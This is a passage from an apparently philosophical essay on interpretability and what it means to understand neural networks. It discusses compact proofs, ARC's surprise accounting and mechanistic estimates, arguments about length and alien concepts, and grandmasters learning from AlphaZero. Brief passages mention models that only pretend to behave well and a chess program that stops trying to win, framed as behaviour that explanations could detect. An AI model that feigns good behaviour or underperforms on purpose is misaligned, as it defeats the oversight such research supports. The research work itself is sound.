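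Perhaps Ana and M together are enough to count as "we". Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, distinguishes individuals who use AI as a tool, teams that may include AI systems as collaborators, and AI systems that pursue their own aims. Toon notes that we often attribute understanding to groups, as when we say that scientists at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, understand why fundamental particles have mass. Probably no single physicist there could explain every part of the experiments and the theory, but each part has somebody who can, and they can question one another. If Ana's company counted M as a member of its team, it could truthfully say "We understand why our chatbot refuses" in the way that a company can say "We speak Finnish" because one employee does. The other employees still need the Finnish speaker to translate, and if no human can take in F, M cannot translate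 it for its human colleagues.

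## Scoring explanations of networks without a reader

An exam requires someone to take it, but researchers could score file F without a reader by comparing its length with how much follows from it. Such a score looks most attractive if understanding something consists of having a short description from which the rest follows.

### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019) defends a view of this kind, on which understanding something means having a small core of information and being able to generate the rest from it. Wilkenfeld's logic students, who have just crammed for an exam, may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he can't. He has never memorised it because he can rebuild it from a few rules and strategies. When he was a graduate student, a friend memorised a whole proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one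 step.

On his definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can use a shorter accurate description to generate more information about it that is useful in the context. He measures length by minimum description length, a statistical method that adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. A sequence of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to write out, but the rule takes only a few. If a thousand of the digits broke the rule, listing their positions would add about 20 bits each, for a total of only about 20,000 bits.

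Mira, who grasped the description of the adding network's five circles, fits the definition well because she could work out the rest from a few sentences, while Leo could only repeat them. A later model, in *Compressing Graphs*, combines Wilkenfeld's idea with Grimm's emphasis on structure by representing what a person understands with a graph that she can compress.

### What is wrong with a zip file

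Zip programs shrink a file by replacing repeated patterns with references to earlier copies. Zipping a network's weights produces a shorter file from which a computer can restore every weight, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network. The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits this objection to Jake Mendel.

Wilkenfeld considers a similar case, in which somebody stores a proof by exploiting its repeated symbols. He replies that his definition is about persons. A computer might store a proof that way, but it would be surprising if any person could, and he thinks tying understanding to how people process information is a merit of his account. His reply excludes the zip file, but it excludes F for the same reason and does not identify anything wrong with either.

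The forum post looks for a defect in the zip file itself. When we understand something, we can answer a question about one part of it without going through everything we know, whereas a computer generally has to unpack a zip file from some earlier point to recover one item. The post compares understanding to a locally decodable code, which lets a computer recover any one bit of a message by reading a few bits of the encoded version. If the computer may read only two bits, the code's length must grow exponentially with the length of the message. But much of that length is needed so that the code still works when part of it is damaged. A computer can read any bit of a plain copy of the message directly. It can do the same with the original list of weights, so quick access cannot be what the zip file lacks as an explanation.

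Some comments on the post suggest a better diagnosis, that the zip file compresses the wrong thing. One commenter guessed that weights shrink mainly because computers store that kind of number wastefully, and proposed zipping random numbers to see whether they shrink about as much. Another gave four example weights, 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785, which together rotate a point by 54 degrees. (The commenter wrote 36.) A zip program may detect that two of them are equal, but it can't use the fact that together they form a rotation. A third pointed out that the training data, the network's design and the learning procedure also determine its behaviour, but that deriving the behaviour from them takes a lot of work. A score for explanations should therefore measure how much easier an explanation makes it to establish what the network does.

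### Proofs that get shorter as explanations get better

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this with formal proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, on a bigger version of the toy network's task, in which the network had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

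They took one of the networks apart and found that it works by attending and copying. Attention is the step in which a transformer sets how much of each number to pass on, and this network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the number one below. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, it puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49. It then copies what it attends to, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four are that small, which happens in about one set of four in 7,000. The other 150 networks worked the same way.

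Each proof sets a lower limit on a network's accuracy. It consists of a program that computes the limit from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the limit cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in its program, and called a proof tight if its limit was close to the true accuracy. They devised 102 ways of constructing such proofs, three of which are in the table.

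| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use details of how each works | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof in the first row is correct and as tight as possible, but it explains nothing. It repeats the written-out calculation 16.8 million times, and it would look the same for a network that looked up its answers in a stored table. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. The interesting proofs lie between these two. The proof in the second row relies on the order of the inputs barely mattering, and on it being enough to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), of which there are fewer than 262,144.

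The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers needed to specify the parts of the network that the proof treats as a black box. The brute-force proof allows the network to assign any 64 scores to each of 16.8 million inputs, so its count is about a billion. Shorter proofs tended to have lower counts, and Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. This relation is partly built in, because a proof that leaves less unexplained has less to check. More impressively, the second proof is four million times shorter than the first and guarantees only 4.6 percentage points less, which would be hard to achieve if the network did not work roughly as they describe.

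The guarantees get much weaker as the proofs get shorter, because the description of the network is not exact. Attending and copying account for nearly all of what the network does, but the description leaves small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose there are 100 such errors and each shifts a score up or down by 0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total shift is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score the same way, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof cannot show this. Two of the shorter proofs used only a standard matrix decomposition to bound these errors, and guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in larger networks, where errors pass through more components.

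Later work applied the method to networks that do modular addition and to a wider family of mathematical operations. The guarantees were useful there too, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. The paper proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a second network trained to re-describe the first one's activations as features. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs as a test of any mechanistic explanation, however people found it. A program uses the explanation to compute a guarantee, so nobody has to read the explanation, and the score depends on how tight the guarantee is and how much computing it takes.

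### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human intentions, supported the work on compact proofs but regards provable guarantees for large networks as unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that this is because a lack of structure is hard to prove. For instance, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no reason for any digit to be favoured, but nobody has proved it.

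ARC therefore uses what it calls heuristic explanations instead of proofs. A heuristic explanation assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and makes a best guess on that basis. The guess about π is one tenth, and anyone who finds a pattern in the digits can revise it. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest of four numbers. The explanation roughly follows the second proof in the table, but it estimates the leftover errors where the proof assumes the worst case, and its estimates come much closer to the true accuracy.

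ARC had already dropped the requirement that people be able to read the result. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, it calls finding an explanation that humans can comprehend a "significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all. But if neither proof nor a reader decides whether an explanation is good, something else has to, and ARC proposed a method called surprise accounting. The surprise of an event is measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads carries one. The total for an explanation is

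total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that is true for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. The two terms correspond roughly to the length and tightness of a proof, but they can be added because both are in bits.

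ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Each half of the circuit combines all eight inputs in pairs, through seven AND or OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, until one value is left. A final gate combines the two values. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each output might as well have been FALSE, so each carries one bit and the total is 256 bits. Now suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. This costs one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of values, so each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The total is

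1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

She then compares the NOT gates in the two halves. At the eight places where the inputs come in, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other has none. At the seven later places the halves match. Noticing these 15 facts costs 15 bits. It follows that the values entering the two halves are always opposite, a correlation of −1. She has not yet looked at which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, so she treats them as random. Half the time, two corresponding gates will be of different kinds and their outputs will still be opposite. The other half of the time they will be of the same kind, and on average no correlation will be left. The correlation therefore halves with each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This makes it slightly less likely that both values reaching the final gate are FALSE, and raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25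 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The total is now

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

Finally, she sees that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Describing this takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and reversing the inputs also reverses the output. For example, "not a, or not b" is TRUE exactly when "a and b" is FALSE. The two halves therefore always disagree, and an OR gate that receives one TRUE and one FALSE returns TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 16 + 7 + 0 = 23 bits. ARC built the circuit by making one half at random and adding a reversed copy, so it does not expect a better explanation to exist.

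The pattern in the NOT gates is half of the mechanism, yet finding it improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit until somebody finds the other half. An explanation can therefore score poorly even when it is a step forward. A person can understand the final explanation from one sentence, but the total would be the same if somebody rewrote those 23 bits in a code that only a program could follow.

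Under surprise accounting, an explanation can also be a list. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation of its answers, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise. But a zip file of the weights does not lower the total, because it leaves the network's accuracy as surprising as before.

### Estimates that have to compete with sampling

ARC now mostly speaks of mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of a network's behaviour, such as its accuracy, deduced from its internal structure. The ordinary way to estimate accuracy is to run the network on a random sample of inputs and count the right answers. Sampling takes little compute and is reliable, but according to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), it shows only that there is a reason for the result, not what the reason is.

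Suppose a network takes strings of 30 bits, of which there are about a billion, and outputs 1 on each of the hundred that a researcher tries. Sampling suggests that its average output is close to 1. A mechanistic method may not assume that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones. If it has only a crude analysis that predicts an average of 0, it will count just the hundred observed outputs and estimate the average at about one in ten million. ARC wants the method to return 1 only if it has a structural reason to, even though the resulting estimate looks perverse here. One ARC researcher admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume that unseen behaviour is like observed behaviour.

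Deduction is useful for estimating the chances of rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three failures at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately.

ARC's working conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, if it is given an explanation of the particular network that is not much longer than the network's list of weights. Sampling is a clear standard because its error is known. With N samples, the expected squared error is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the quantity being measured. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, σ² is 0.953 ×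 0.047, or about 0.045, so 10,000 samples typically give its accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

As first stated, the principle had a loophole: an explanation could simply contain the right figure for the method to copy out. ARC closed it by requiring good answers, on average, to questions chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. Mira could meet this requirement, but Leo could not. F comes with a checker, whereas ARC relies on the accuracy of the estimates and does not require the method to be able to verify the explanation.

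ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) showed that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling for one class of networks, simple layered ones with random, untrained weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate averages, variances and more complicated correlations of the activations, without running the network. For example, if a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. For networks with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, the method is about n times faster than sampling for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. It could also estimate, to within 30%, the probabilities of some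 events that were a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of arithmetic.

ARC acknowledges that these results have limits. The method works less well as layers are added, and it often takes longer than sampling in practice because ARC has not adapted it to the hardware. More importantly, the results are for networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain. ARC compares this work to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

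### Small networks that nobody fully understands

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard it is to fully understand even small networks. It contains trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and has not succeeded.

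ARC considers a network fully understood when there is a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. The smallest network it works through has 10 weights and has to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive coefficients that differ between six regions of the input space. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as the right coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal, and they are equal to within one part in about 2,000. The network therefore fails only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly the same, and ARC calculates an error rate of one in 13,000, close to the rate it measured. The explanation relies on 40 bits, made up of 14 for facts about the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger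 in the four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation.

This analysis goes through the regions one at a time, much as the brute-force proof goes through the inputs. ARC accepts it here because there are so few regions, but their number grows exponentially as a network gets deeper. The network with 432 weights takes ten numbers as input and has 16 neurons. ARC found that one neuron keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and that others compute the largest number with a different one left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand on this principle that is right 99% of the time, against 95.3% for the trained one. But it can describe only 5 of the 16 neurons this way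 and has not been able to turn what it knows into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, so by ARC's own standard the explanation is incomplete.

Most philosophers discussed so far would give ARC's researchers more credit than that, because the researchers know what some of the neurons compute and why it helps, and can predict what would happen if the largest number came last. Grimm would say they have grasped part of how the network works. This adds little to their score until it yields an estimate that competes with sampling. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but may not call it "interpretability".

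### Two bets and a sceptic

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that one of the two bets behind the programme is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If a simulation of billiard balls repeatedly leaves them on one side of the table, for example, people can eventually work out why, and their analysis will roughly agree with the result. Christiano thinks this very likely holds for neural networks too. At present he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematical problem, but he cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

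The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, finds very complex behaviour, and ARC hopes that a similar search will find the explanations. Christiano puts this at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant, and thinks that if the programme is going to fail there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Explaining the networks in AlgZoo would be "a huge milestone", he adds. (A commenter claims to have derived the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights, but the code is private.)

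David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks the ambitious plan has about zero chance of working. His greatest worry is that some of a network's behaviors have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 completes "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what its training data contained. If ARC accepts this as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as another. An explanation that took the model's good behavior as a brute fact would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

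Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now takes only facts about the data as given and aims to explain everything the network computes from them. ARC used to consider treating the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but now it wants to deduce from a chess program's workings how much less often the program would win without its queen. It prefers simple facts about the data, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible method would not start from it.

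Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be shorter and, by most standards, better. But the model does not use Newton's theory, and a search that tried to rediscover it could run out of computing power before it reached anything important. Scoring explanations by shortness raises a further problem, because an account based on gravity would explain apples and the Moon well but would be false as an account of the model.

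Christiano answered that ARC no longer tries to decide what is worth explaining. It wants one explanation, about as long as the list of weights, that helps answer typical questions about the network, and it leaves unimportant details to be computed when someone asks a question. This addresses the worry about priorities but, as he admitted, makes the plan more ambitious. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond constructively. He had written earlier that he would be extremely impressed by a method that explained several small networks performing different tasks. By Christiano's account, ARC cannot yet do this for even the simplest ones.

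### Whether a good score is understanding

One reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program with an excellent score would look like if ARC succeeded in producing one. He said it should predict how often the program beats a given opponent, with less computation than playing the games would take. It should also reveal when the program has stopped trying to win, because the predicted chance of winning would fall, although the word "trying" would appear nowhere in the output. The explanation would not enable anyone to explain the rules of chess to a human.

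People who had only the predictions would, like Ana with her phone, know what the network would do but not why. Wilkenfeld says that someone who merely knows which button starts a program that makes extensive predictions does not understand much. The predictions would still be useful, especially about events too rare to observe.

In Khalifa's terms, a low total surprise is evidence that F belongs to the nexus of correct explanations and leaves out what makes no difference, but it is not evidence that anyone has grasped F. ARC aims for "full, algorithmic understanding", which it contrasts with the partial, human understanding that most researchers want.

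A mechanistic estimate requires an explanation and an algorithm that uses it to answer new questions. Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding requires an accurate, compact representation and a process that generates useful information from it, so ARC's explanation and algorithm would together meet every condition except belonging to a person. He uses that condition to exclude compressions such as a zip file, which is short but useless to a human mind. ARC's requirement excludes the zip file without mentioning people, because a program that has only the zipped weights can answer questions about the network only by restoring and running it. If the point of Wilkenfeld's condition was to exclude such cases, he no longer needs it and could allow that ARC's algorithm understands a network to some degree. He could also keep it because he is interested in human understanding, but the algorithm would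 then fail to qualify because of his choice of subject.

Even on the generous reading, the algorithm would understand in a narrow way. It would be good at estimating how often something happens or would have happened, but it could not answer a question such as "Why did the network refuse both this request and the one about fireworks?" unless somebody turned that into a request for a number. Understanding by an algorithm alone is also only a possibility so far, because the trained networks that ARC more or less fully understands are so small that its researchers understand them too, by working through them by hand.

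## Too long to read, or built from concepts people lack

ARC hopes for explanations about as long as a network's list of weights. A program could use such an explanation of a large language model, but no person could read it. File F, the checked account of why a chatbot refused a request, might be unreadable for the same reason, or it might be short but rely on concepts that nobody has. If the file is too long, readers can share the work or ask for a summary, but a summary won't help if it contains words they cannot come to understand.

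### One statement for each weight

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla has 70 billion weights. If an account of it described each weight in twenty words, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 10,700 years to finish it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the weights of today's advanced models fill terabytes. If each weight takes two bytes, a single terabyte holds 500 billion of them, and the same reader would need about 76,000 years.

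Ten thousand people who each read for 2,000 hours a year could finish the account of Chinchilla in less than five years. But like the hundred readers who divided F between them, none would know how the parts fit together. An account that one person could read would have to be far shorter. A 100,000-word book has room for 5,000 statements of this length, or one for every 14 million of Chinchilla's weights.

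### Summaries, levels and notes

Suppose a machine sorts the 70 billion statements into groups of a hundred, summarises each group in one statement, and then summarises the summaries in the same way. After five rounds, seven statements remain. A reader who wants to know why the model refused a request could start with these seven, pick the relevant one, read the hundred statements under it, and continue down to individual weights. She would read about 500 statements in some 40 minutes.

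This works only if everything relevant to her question is on one branch. If the refusal depends on thousands of statements scattered across the tree, she would have to find and combine them all, which Carla could not do even with the whole file in her memory. A summary can state how two branches affect each other, but there are soon too many pairs to read about, as there were with neurons.

Some systems have levels at which people can ignore the details below, as physicists ignore individual molecules when they predict the pressure of a gas. Nobody knows whether large language models have levels like this for most of what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations in terms of small parts may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, though they think researchers can get past this limit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a discouraging example from biology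 in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough for them to understand how it works.

The right level also depends on the reader's purpose, since a summary of F could satisfy a user but not an engineer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision".

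Notes, databases and search tools let a reader look up what she has forgotten, so they help a great deal with a long chain of simple steps. She can check a thousand-line proof by keeping only a few lines in mind at a time. But the tools do not let her consider more statements at once. If an outcome depends on several hundred conditions together, she can look up each one and still not see what would happen if three of them changed.

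### How much people can explain so far

Anthropic's circuit tracing is one method for producing readable accounts of language models. As *WASD* (2026) describes it, researchers build a replacement model, which approximates the original but has some parts that are easier to interpret. They run it on a single prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active parts influenced one another and the output. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may first identify the state as Texas and then go from Texas to Austin. An attribution graph can show whether it took that intermediate step.

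Anthropic's researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour they could explain. They also said that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a reader who understands the graph for a prompt about Dallas has to check separately whether the model handles one about Chicago the same way.

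An attribution graph is slow to read because somebody has to sort its features into groups with a common meaning. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do this. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those people made. It produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Patel and colleagues then used it to annotate 1,000 graphs for continuations of Wikipedia text, and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't increase the fraction of the studied model's computation that a graph captures. People will probably never read an interesting graph that the language model overlooks.

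Cammarata's 70% is the share of neurons with one main meaning, and ARC's researchers have met their own much stricter standard only for tiny networks. None of these figures measures the share of a modern model's behaviour that people can explain, and it is not obvious how to define that share. A model answers some kinds of question millions of times a day and others almost never, so an explanation that covers most of its answers could omit most of its abilities.

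Rare cases may also be the hardest to explain. Chris Olah, who led the early work on features, has suggested that networks may contain extremely rare features, possibly the vast majority of their features, and that researchers may be unable to detect those below a certain frequency. He compared them to dark matter, according to the policy writer Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Olah adds that such features matter less because they are uncommon. This is reasonable on average, but a feature that responds once in a billion words could still determine what a model does in an emergency.

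### Whether a huge model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people will ever have a readable account of a large model's behaviour. Their main argument is roughly this:

1. People can grasp an explanation and work with it only if it is short, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
2. If a paragraph could capture what a terabyte of weights does, engineers could replace the model with something far smaller and more efficient.
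3. It is unlikely that they could, since simple systems have not matched what large models do.
4. So a large model probably has no explanation that people can grasp.

To support the third step, they cite a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

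The second step confuses explaining a model with replacing it. Kinetic theory can explain in a few sentences why heating a gas raises its pressure, but nobody could use those sentences to reconstruct the path of a single molecule. An explanation only has to answer a question, so the summary that cited the words "bleach" and "mix" could answer Ana's question without doing anything else the chatbot does. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that advocates of mechanistic interpretability also want assurance that a model will behave well in every situation. That reply is fair, because a paragraph cannot provide such assurance.

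The first step is also too strict. People understand many things they could not fit in a paragraph, such as tax law or the history of a war, because they can move between an outline and the details. Part of a model's bulk is probably separate facts, such as the capitals of countries, and a long list of facts is no harder to understand than an encyclopedia. But this reply works only if the rest of the model is organised so that readers can take it one part at a time, like the tree of summaries.

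Hinton's point is harder to answer. The network that adds on a circle can be described much more simply than by listing its weights, but people could already write a program for modular addition. Programmers tried and failed for decades to write rules for recognising objects in photographs. A trained network might still contain rules that were too unusual for programmers to think of but are simple enough to understand. There is some evidence of such rules in chess, but for recognising pedestrians this is mostly speculation.

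Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that shortening an account removes the unusual cases, where risks often arise. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns, so they may overlook exceptions. None of the replies above answers this objection. A true summary of why the chatbot refuses requests about bleach might not cover a request in an invented language.

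Ball argues for a similar conclusion using an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes at least as much computation as running it. Wolfram thinks machine learning succeeds partly because it can exploit such processes. If he is right, people can trace a network's steps and observe that it happens to work, but there will be no higher-level explanation to find.

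Not everything a network does can be irreducible, meaning predictable only by running the network. Mira predicted which inputs would cause errors without running it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that a network can handle new examples only by using regularities in its training data, and that anything regular has a description shorter than a list of its behaviour. But that description may still be far too long to read, and some behaviours may still be irreducible. Ball himself expects researchers to make networks fairly predictable, and perhaps very predictable, but never perfectly so.

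Hendrycks and Hiscott propose what they call a top-down approach to understanding AI, in which researchers start from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without starting from molecules. This method has, for example, made models more honest and harder to attack. Their proposal is about which level of description to use, so they seem to accept that people can understand a large model at some level. However, most of their examples concern control. A researcher who can make a model more honest by adjusting a pattern of activity has learned something about what the pattern does, but may not know why the model lied.

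### Machine concepts and human concepts

Suppose instead that F is a single sentence: "The network refused because the request was glemmish." The checker certifies that the sentence is true and that being glemmish made the difference. Ana can remember and repeat the sentence, but she doesn't have the concept that "glemmish" stands for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this kind of case using sets. Let C_M be the concepts a machine can understand and C_H the concepts a human interpreter can. If C_H includes all of C_M, the human can understand every concept in the machine's computation. Otherwise some machine concepts are outside C_H, and the set of these is written C_M \ C_H. The human may be able to learn many of them. A beginner at chess lacks the concept of a pin, an attack on a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one, but she can learn it in a minute. Other concepts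 may need more effort, a good translation or a better explanation.

The alien concepts, C_A, are those that affect the network's computation but that people still can't translate after all this. Ana can come to understand the refusal if "glemmish" names a concept she can learn, but not if it names an alien one, however much time she has. Even if F contains no alien concepts, it may be 70 billion statements long.

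Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It has two forms:

- **Strong:** humans can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose implicit explanatory knowledge lies within a certain complexity class.
- **Weak:** humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence.

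The strong form assumes that people have enough time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and other aids to thinking. It therefore sets aside most of the problem of length and is about what people could understand in principle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for the principle's truth, and they invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. They do argue that if even the weak form is false, interpretability researchers would face obstacles they could not overcome and should consider working on something else. This makes it worth finding out whether the principle is true, but gives no reason to believe it.

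The principle is also hard to test as it stands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of "explanatory complexity class" to future work, so a defender could always say that a network nobody could understand belonged to a higher class. The weak form has a different problem, since "most" could leave out the behaviour people care about. If people could understand why a model gave 99.9% of its answers, the model would satisfy the weak form on most ways of counting, even if the remaining answers included every one that caused serious harm.

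### Deutsch and McGinn on the limits of human minds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to a view that the physicist David Deutsch defends in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Deutsch argues that human beings can in principle understand anything that anyone can. He starts from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can do any calculation that another computer can do, given enough time and memory. People can follow any program step by step and extend their memory with pen and paper. Deutsch infers that another intelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and that people can make up for both with tools. He thinks that claiming some things are permanently beyond human understanding, although another mind could explain them, is like appealing to the supernatural.

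The weak point is the step from calculating to understanding, because Carla could work through F by hand and still not see why the network refused. Deutsch could respond that understanding is a kind of computation, so Carla could carry out that computation too. But she would be following instructions, and the understanding might belong only to the larger system of Carla and her paper, much as Beisbart said of a scientist who relies on a network.

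The philosopher Colin McGinn argues for the opposite view in his article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron, for example, but electrons are still real. McGinn thinks human minds have similar limits, and his main example is the property of the brain that explains consciousness. People learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through their senses. McGinn argues that neither source reveals the property that connects the two, and that people could not infer it from either.

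That argument does not apply to neural networks, since researchers can inspect any number in a network and change it to see what happens. But McGinn's general point still applies. If other animals cannot form certain concepts, there may be some that humans cannot form either. Deutsch would answer that humans differ from monkeys in kind, because people can create new explanations without limit. The history of science gives this some support, since people have repeatedly acquired concepts their ancestors lacked, such as gene and electron. But that history is a biased sample, because it includes only the concepts people managed to acquire.

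McGinn shows that some concepts could be beyond human minds, and Deutsch shows that a lack of speed and memory would not by itself make anything incomprehensible to us. We can't tell from either argument whether the concepts in a particular network are beyond us, and the obvious way to find out is to try to learn them.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to try, because machines play it better than any human and each move is easy to check. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts,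 such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". This is a looser use of "alien" than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, because people may be able to learn concepts the researchers didn't test for.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people some of the concepts they lacked. They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts without deciding in advance what to look for, and kept only those that did not already appear in human play and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

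They then worked with four grandmasters, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title. Each player solved chess puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The players received no definitions of the concepts, so they had to learn from the examples. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. After studying the solutions, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

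The smallest gain is weak evidence. If 48 puzzles are divided equally among three rounds, each round has 16, and one more correct answer raises the score by about six points. A larger study would also need a comparison group who practised on ordinary puzzles, because players may improve just by getting used to the task. Still, it is impressive that some of the best players in the world learned anything from so few examples, and a gain of 42 points is hard to explain by one or two lucky guesses.

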